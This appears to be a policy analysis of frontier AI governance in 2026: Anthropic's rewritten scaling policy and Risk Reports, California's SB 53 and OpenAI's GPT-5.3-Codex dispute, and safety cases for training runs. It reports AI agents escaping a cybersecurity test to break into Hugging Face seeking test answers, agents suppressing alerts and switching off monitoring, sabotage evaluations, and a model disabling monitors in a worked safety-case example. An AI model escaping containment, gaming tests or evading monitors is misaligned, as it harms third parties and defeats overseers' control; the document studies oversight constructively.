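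Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This explains the omission but does not justify it, because nobody had weighed the danger and decided to accept it. The explanation can help other developers find the same mistake, which Anthropic gave as one reason for disclosing it. But a duty to justify omissions can only cover those a developer knows about, and in February Anthropic could not have explained the absence of filters that it believed were running.

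Anthropic then had one of its models search the contractors' messages for dangerous biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February to "low", and said it was now more likely that other failures of this kind exist. A company that only wanted to reassure the public would probably not have corrected an old rating.

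Anthropic's practice changed in some ways between the February and August reports. The filters now cover the contractors' platforms, and the August report included Model 2, an unreleased system that was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. On a plain reading of the EU AI Act, a developer would not have to tell anyone about such a model. However, each of the four risk chapters in February ended with a section comparing Anthropic's practice with its recommendations to the industry. The August chapter on misalignment has no such section, which makes any comparison harder to find.

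### When competitors' risks become the reason

Anthropic can also defend going ahead with a marginal risk argument, which points to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The argument is much stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help a terrorist build a known weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the danger. Yet the danger would disappear if all five withdrew their models.

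Sabotage by a company's own models is different. If each of five companies independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the combined risk is about 4.9%. If one company stops, the risk falls to about 3.9%, so that company was adding almost a full percentage point, however careless the other four were. To justify carrying on, it would need a further argument, such as that its safety research makes the others less dangerous.

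The policy partly addresses this problem by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk competitors already create. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument to continue, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement is a good one, because a company that blames its competitors for the danger should be able to show that it tried to have all of them restrained.

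If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust's members elect a majority of the board. For an ordinary report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide and then inform the board and the trust. Anyone relying heavily on a marginal risk argument must therefore persuade both bodies, although both are part of the company's own governance. Anthropic did not need this extra approval in February because it rated all four risks as low.

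### Who checks the reports

The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that serious.

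Under the policy, a reviewer should publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report. The reviewer can criticise Anthropic's reasoning and its redactions but cannot stop a release. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not used this power.

Anthropic has nevertheless invited METR to review parts of both reports. In its first review of the February report's chapter on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". After learning what Anthropic planned to change, METR no longer objected to how the report presented its evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. The outside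 review led to a factual correction, which shareholders of British companies cannot usually expect when a company gives a poor explanation.

METR's independence varied from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For a review METR published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive private data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. The November terms are much better for readers, who would never have learned of a veto under the other terms.

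Anthropic also had Mythos 5 check a draft of the misalignment chapter and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. Its output described the chapter as largely faithful but included three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic still left the incident out. Outsiders could learn from the published criticism that something important was missing, but a review by the company's own product does not replace an independent one.

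### Redefining the thresholds

Karnofsky and his colleagues hoped that dropping the pause would make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has rewritten two thresholds since then.

The first concerned new biological and chemical weapons, and used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which Anthropic says fits the danger better. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in its August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic would have had great difficulty reaching that conclusion under the old wording. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a model can save an expert team some time without making a new pandemic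 much more likely. But a company that moves a threshold no longer has to explain why it lacks the safeguards tied to the old one.

The second threshold concerned automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain.

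In July, Anthropic clarified that to meet the threshold, progress must be fast compared with the past, as well as with what would have happened without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed of research, but the models would not have crossed the threshold, because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not a sign of that.

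Outside reviewers were less sure where Anthropic's models stood. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which is a large rise but still well short of the ability to replace the whole research staff.

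Crossing the automated-research threshold would no longer force a pause, but it could still make outside review compulsory. Anthropic therefore has less incentive than before to avoid declaring the threshold crossed, but it still has some. It may have changed the definitions simply because the old ones were bad, and it publishes each change. An outside body with the power to approve new thresholds could better judge whether a change was meant to fix a bad definition or to avoid triggering a requirement.

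### Was it right to drop the pause?

Anthropic mainly argues that safety is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

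Anthropic's second argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to add very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to decide that its models were just below the threshold. The difficulties of February 2026 make this plausible. The August report is some evidence that lower stakes encourage candour, since Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure and raised two risk ratings. But Anthropic had also disclosed lapses under the old policy, and nobody can know whether it would have hidden this failure under that policy.

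Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. Relying on the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Since they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the reports' coverage of internal models.

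Williams and Freund still expect the change to make the release of a dangerously risky model more likely. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought intense public scrutiny, and perhaps government intervention. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high and then defends carrying on is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap, or board approval for releases above a certain capability.

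The argument continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitment to slow down or stop among several reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to expensive choices Anthropic had made for safety, including strong biological safeguards and support for California's law on frontier AI. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it would pause, because a pause could cost it far more and would come just when competitors were catching up.

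Anthropic could also have combined a promise to pause with a duty to publish reasons. It could have retained the promise for the few dangers where its own conduct matters most, such as sabotage by its internal models, and relied on published explanations for risks that competitors would create anyway. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not say what would lead it to do so.

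### Three companies' competitor clauses

Anthropic's policy still commits the company to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably when a pause would be hardest for Anthropic and its explanation would matter most.

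A third clause covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but it does not have to delay a release.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have approached the problem differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

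| Policy | How competitors' conduct changes the safeguards | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Anthropic may lower them if another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent protection | It must press the US government to regulate the risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic must strengthen them or delay if it leads clearly, or if all close competitors are safe | It needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors |
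| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower them after another developer's unsafe release | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google may not adopt some of them if other developers do not | None specific to the clause |

OpenAI's clause comes closest to requiring an omission rationale. The company cannot lower a safeguard quietly or because it expects a competitor to behave badly, and outsiders can check whether the other developer's model exists. Its weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop many of its own and still be more protective, provided it judged that doing so made the world hardly any more dangerous.

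Google's clause requires the least explanation, and Anthropic's rewrite moved its policy closer to Google's. Anthropic's Risk Reports make up for much of that, because they require regular explanations whether or not competitors behave badly. But Anthropic can amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the trust, and it did so four times between February and July 2026. An outside authority can make Anthropic produce the reports only where the law requires them.

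## California's law and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

California was the first American state to turn a developer's published safety promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking it, and the two disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required.

### What SB 53 requires

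The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law requires the framework to cover certain topics, but the company decides what to promise on each. The topics include how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

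A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must not mislead the public about whether it is following the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

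In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. A court could then have judged their safeguards by a standard they had not written. SB 53 has no such general standard. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

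Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Which omissions need a reason

| What the developer leaves out | What SB 53 requires it to write |
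|---|---|
| A safeguard it never promised | Nothing |
| A safeguard it deletes from its framework, if the change is material | A public justification within 30 days |
| A safeguard it promised but did not apply | No explanation cures the breach |
| Part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret | The nature of the cut and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows |

A developer therefore has to justify leaving out a safeguard only if it once promised to use it, and even then it can drop the safeguard before giving its reasons. For example, a company might promise to test every new model for its ability to deceive people, delete that promise on 4 February, and release a model without the test on 5 February. It appears to have followed its framework as it stood on the day of release. It has until 6 March to publish the new text and its reasons, and those reasons don't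 need an official's approval.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain changes to its framework. It is stricter than comply or explain for promises still in the framework, because a company that breaks one cannot avoid the fine by publishing a good reason. A developer that finds a promise inconvenient should amend it openly before departing from it, and the complaint against OpenAI was that it had not done so.

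### High cyber capability, with or without autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, contains the competitor clause described earlier and sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that include "High" and "Critical". A model has High cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

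According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity and the first to pass its thresholds on all three of its cyber benchmarks. On one benchmark, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level, but took precautions because it could not rule this out. The company monitored customers' requests automatically and required people who often made high-risk requests to verify their identity.

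Those measures protect against customers who misuse the model. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. These safeguards matter inside OpenAI as well as outside, because its engineers use new models on the company's own systems.

| | Preparedness Framework | System card |
|---|---|---|
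| When OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment | When a model has High cyber capability, in wording that OpenAI concedes could seem to cover any internal use | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, that it had always meant the narrower rule, and that it would clarify the wording in future versions.

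The Midas Project, the watchdog that also challenged Google over Deep Think, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, and had therefore probably broken SB 53. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

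OpenAI's narrower rule is defensible as safety policy. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its plan after an hour would have difficulty copying itself out of the company or sabotaging a long research project. But SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it published, even if the rule it meant to write is sensible. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would stop developers from benefiting from their own unclear drafting.

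### An untested condition

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this and no threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. Without a threshold, nobody can say what score would have required the safeguards.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

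However, the model solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. In Irregular's other challenges, it often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. It also did no better than the previous model on OpenAI's research tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and they may well have been right.

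However, while OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not reliably measure. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber capability, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told models to sabotage another AI system. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. OpenAI's argument relied partly on inability and partly on the model's apparent lack of any tendency to misbehave. Apollo's results offer some support for the second part, since it rarely saw the model deceive anyone unprompted. The sabotage tests were also short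 and simple, and did not show whether the model could have avoided detection in a real company.

### The note as an omission rationale

OpenAI published its explanation on release day, when its own staff were already using the model. If the safeguards were meant to protect OpenAI during internal use, it should have justified leaving them out before that use began. The psychological experiments described earlier suggest that this timing matters, because people who have to explain a view they have already committed to mostly defend it.

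OpenAI's explanation appears in a short note at the end of a passage on internal use. OpenAI did not address it to a regulator or ask anyone to agree with it. The Safety Advisory Group could have objected within the company. Outside the company, only the attorney general could have challenged it in court under SB 53, and he would have had to prove that OpenAI broke its framework. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

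The note is still better than most explanations British companies give for departing from the governance code, because OpenAI identified the rule, stated its interpretation and admitted that the wording could mislead. In the same passage, OpenAI said it was instead monitoring its staff's use of Codex models and reviewing the results afterwards. It acknowledged that these checks could not prevent harm, because they happened after the event, and that they would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards for internal use.

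After that admission, OpenAI's defence depends heavily on its reading of the framework. If the safeguards were required, the company had more or less conceded that its monitoring was not good enough to replace them. The note also omits what the missing safeguards would have cost and when OpenAI expected to have them, both of which would help a reader judge the omission itself.

OpenAI called the note a clarification rather than a change. A material change to the framework would have triggered the 30-day rule and required a published justification, but a clarification of what the company had always meant arguably did not. A developer that can choose between these descriptions can easily avoid the law's only express duty to justify dropping a safeguard.

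### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which concluded that they were trying to find the test's answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents, lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

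These were not the same models as GPT-5.3-Codex, and nothing published so far shows that the safeguards missing in February would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI made a similar judgement in both cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer adds a safeguard only after deciding that a model is capable enough to need it, underestimating the model can leave it without that safeguard when it is needed.

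SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is that the law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and an intrusion into a company's servers can be serious without hurting anyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the gap a mistake.

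OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law amended to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The incident may have changed the company's mind. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since a developer that has just taken on expensive precautions would like its competitors to bear the same expense.

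### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident. He served OpenAI with a demand for information on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws instead of SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53, nor do the descriptions of the claims by Xinhua and by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes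 after the Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can show that a business practice was "unlawful" by showing that it broke another law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

The two older laws cover different omissions. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people. Bonta says the company misled the public by giving assurances that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. A company that had promised less would be harder to sue on this ground. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so if a court agrees that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, the company could have to add safeguards that it never mentioned in any framework.

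Bonta also accuses OpenAI of giving its public models safeguards that it "deliberately omits or removes" during experiments and training. Some of this has a legitimate reason, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every hacking task. But a model without refusals needs stronger containment and closer monitoring, and Bonta's case is largely that OpenAI had neither.

Bonta will have to prove his case without the reverse burden that helps British prosecutors under section 40, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give details of every incident and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

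OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. His point about being singled out resembles a marginal risk argument, and it is weak because each laboratory that loses control of its agents adds to the total danger. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

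The fines may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, which could produce a far larger sum. The orders he wants would probably matter more than the fines. They would require OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profit it made from the alleged violations.

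### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. One reason was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the level above High.

OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system, which checks a model's activity continuously and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI made the system compulsory when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Since 7 August it has also applied the system whenever Astra uses tools.

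A published price helps people judge an omission. The February note gave no cost for the missing safeguards, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had avoided a trivial expense or a very large one. If a developer now leaves out continuous monitoring of a comparable model, critics can weigh its rough cost against the risk. The monitoring itself will also need oversight. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

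A rewrite on this scale is surely a material change, so it ought to come with a fuller justification than the February note. OpenAI could argue that the 30-day rule covers only its Frontier Governance Framework. But in September it relied on the Preparedness Framework to defend the missing risk tiers for Astra. OpenAI would find it hard to use that framework as a substitute for the legal one while denying that changes to it need a public explanation.

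### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises safeguards against misalignment for every model with High cyber capability, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". Both then release such a model without the safeguards. The first developer faces a fine of up to $1 million, but the second has broken no promise and does not have to explain anything, even though both models are equally dangerous to the public. The first developer therefore has a reason to copy the second's wording next year.

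SB 53 discourages this only slightly. The first company would have to publish a justification for weakening its promise, which could be embarrassing. The second company never has to justify its original vagueness, so the rule is hardest on developers that began with the strongest commitments. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law demands little, since a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its own choice, tell the truth about it and change it when necessary. He thought this made OpenAI's alleged breach "especially embarrassing".

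Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's "trust but verify" approach in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting could leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies choose the safeguards because they have much of the technical expertise, and the evidence they disclose informs later rules. The report discloses that some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

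The events of 2026 give this defence some support. OpenAI's framework was public, so outsiders could compare it with the system card and notice the mismatch. They also learned that a leading developer had made a safeguard depend on a capability for which it had no robust test. OpenAI wrote the note before the Midas Project complained, so the prospect of a fine may have prompted it. Lawmakers deciding what to require next are better informed as a result of these disclosures.

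Verification has been much weaker than disclosure. More than nine months after the Midas Project's complaint, the public still does not know whether any official thinks OpenAI broke its framework in February. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step, and say California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. That decision largely determines whether there is anything to verify, because an inspector can check whether a company applied a safeguard when a model passed a stated test, but can do little with a promise to consider appropriate measures.

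California could deal with this by publishing its own short list of expected safeguards and requiring each large developer to adopt them or explain in its framework why not. Developers would still choose their own methods, but they could no longer avoid explaining an omission by writing a vague framework. However, state officials would have to keep the list up to date, and Singer and colleagues warn that premature rules in this field can entrench measures that do not work.

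## Safety cases: justifying a training run before it continues

California's law holds developers to the safeguards they have promised, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less. A safety case avoids this problem because the developer must justify going ahead at all. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer doesn't have to explain each missing safeguard separately, because a missing safeguard matters only if it leaves a gap in that argument.

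British nuclear engineers first used safety cases formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators had mostly told companies which design rules to follow, and critics said this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

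### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to spend four more weeks training a model to find security flaws. The model practises in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from outside systems. The developer will accept a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that the model breaks into an outside system during those weeks.

| Part of the safety case | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Four weeks of training, in this sandbox, with this monitoring system |
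| Main claim | The chance of a break-in is no more than 1 in 10,000 |
| First sub-claim | The chance that the model escapes from the sandbox is at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Reports from testers who tried to break out, and a review of the sandbox's code |
| Second sub-claim | Monitoring stops at least 19 out of 20 escapes before the model reaches an outside system |
| Evidence | Results of drills with staged escapes |
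| Argument | A break-in requires both an escape and a monitoring failure, so its chance is at most 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000 |

Without the monitoring, the chance of a break-in could be as high as 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, so the safety case fails and the training stops. The developer can restore the monitoring or reduce the risk another way, such as by cutting the sandbox's network connection. If the sandbox alone had kept the risk to 1 in 20,000, the developer could have left out the monitoring without mentioning it.

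A safety case can therefore leave some omissions unexplained. The developer in the example is already below its risk limit, so it does not have to say why it rejected a cheap change that would have halved the remaining risk. British nuclear inspectors would ask for that explanation, because they expect an operator to show that it could not reasonably do more. A regulator that wanted AI developers both to stay below a limit and to justify rejecting further safety measures would have to add the second requirement to the safety case.

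The multiplication also assumes that monitoring works equally well against any model that escapes. A model clever enough to escape might also switch off the alerts. If it managed this half the time, the chance of a break-in would rise to about 1 in 1,900, and the safety case would fail with every safeguard still in place. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case template for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. A reviewer would find it much harder to spot the faulty assumption about monitoring in a case written that way.

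Buhl and colleagues consider it one of the main benefits of safety cases that they expose assumptions. They also say that a developer has to explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why it chose its capability thresholds, and not just show that it followed the framework. A developer with a vague framework would have very little to base that argument on.

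### OpenAI's procedure

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that apply this approach to reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

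OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August after the Hugging Face incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Yang's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that the company announced a pause in training its latest model at about the same time as its training safety guidelines.

The table follows the account of the procedure by Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

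| Who | Role | Power to stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders in charge of the run | Answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident | They can decide not to proceed |
| A colleague | Writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer | None |
| Head or vice-president of research, head of safety, chief scientist | Review the case | Each has a veto |
| Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee | Have access to the case | None in the guidelines |
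| Auditors | Check whether the case is valid | None |

In the dissenting report, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. This is a good response to the finding, described earlier, that people who have committed to a position mostly defend it, because the training team does not have to look for objections to its own plan. The team must answer the report, but it does not have to satisfy the colleague who wrote it.

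The safety case must persuade every reviewer, because any one of them can veto it. Suppose three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a bad case and judged it independently. At least one would veto it 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority vote would stop it only half the time. But the veto would also block about 27% of sound cases if each reviewer wrongly rejected one in ten. OpenAI's reviewers would probably improve on a single reviewer by less than in this example, because they work for the same company and worry about the same competitors. The head of research may also be responsible for the run under review.

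OpenAI wants the leaders in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That should make it harder for executives to set a schedule and leave safety staff to justify it afterwards. How much caution it produces will depend on what else the reviews reward. A leader who gains more from a powerful model than they lose from a near miss still has a reason to write an optimistic case.

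Approval can also lapse. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs. The EU code is much more lenient and gives a developer that loses its safe reference model a six-month grace period.

### Whether colleagues will dissent

The procedure depends on employees willing to criticise a run their managers want. By 12 October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. One, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety-case programme. Another, Tomek Korbak, had helped write *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues), the UK AI Security Institute's defence of the method.

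In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had exceeded their mandates in working with outside organisations. They warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the risks of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

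The letter gives only one side of a dispute about the researchers' conduct. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who do not know what might get them dismissed will probably write milder dissenting reports. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving the job to an outside auditor or guaranteeing that reports will not count against the employees who write them.

### What is in force

Bu and Yang both say that OpenAI has begun to follow the guidelines internally. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still working on a framework to codify them. Until it finishes the framework, it can change or waive a step without breaking a formal rule.

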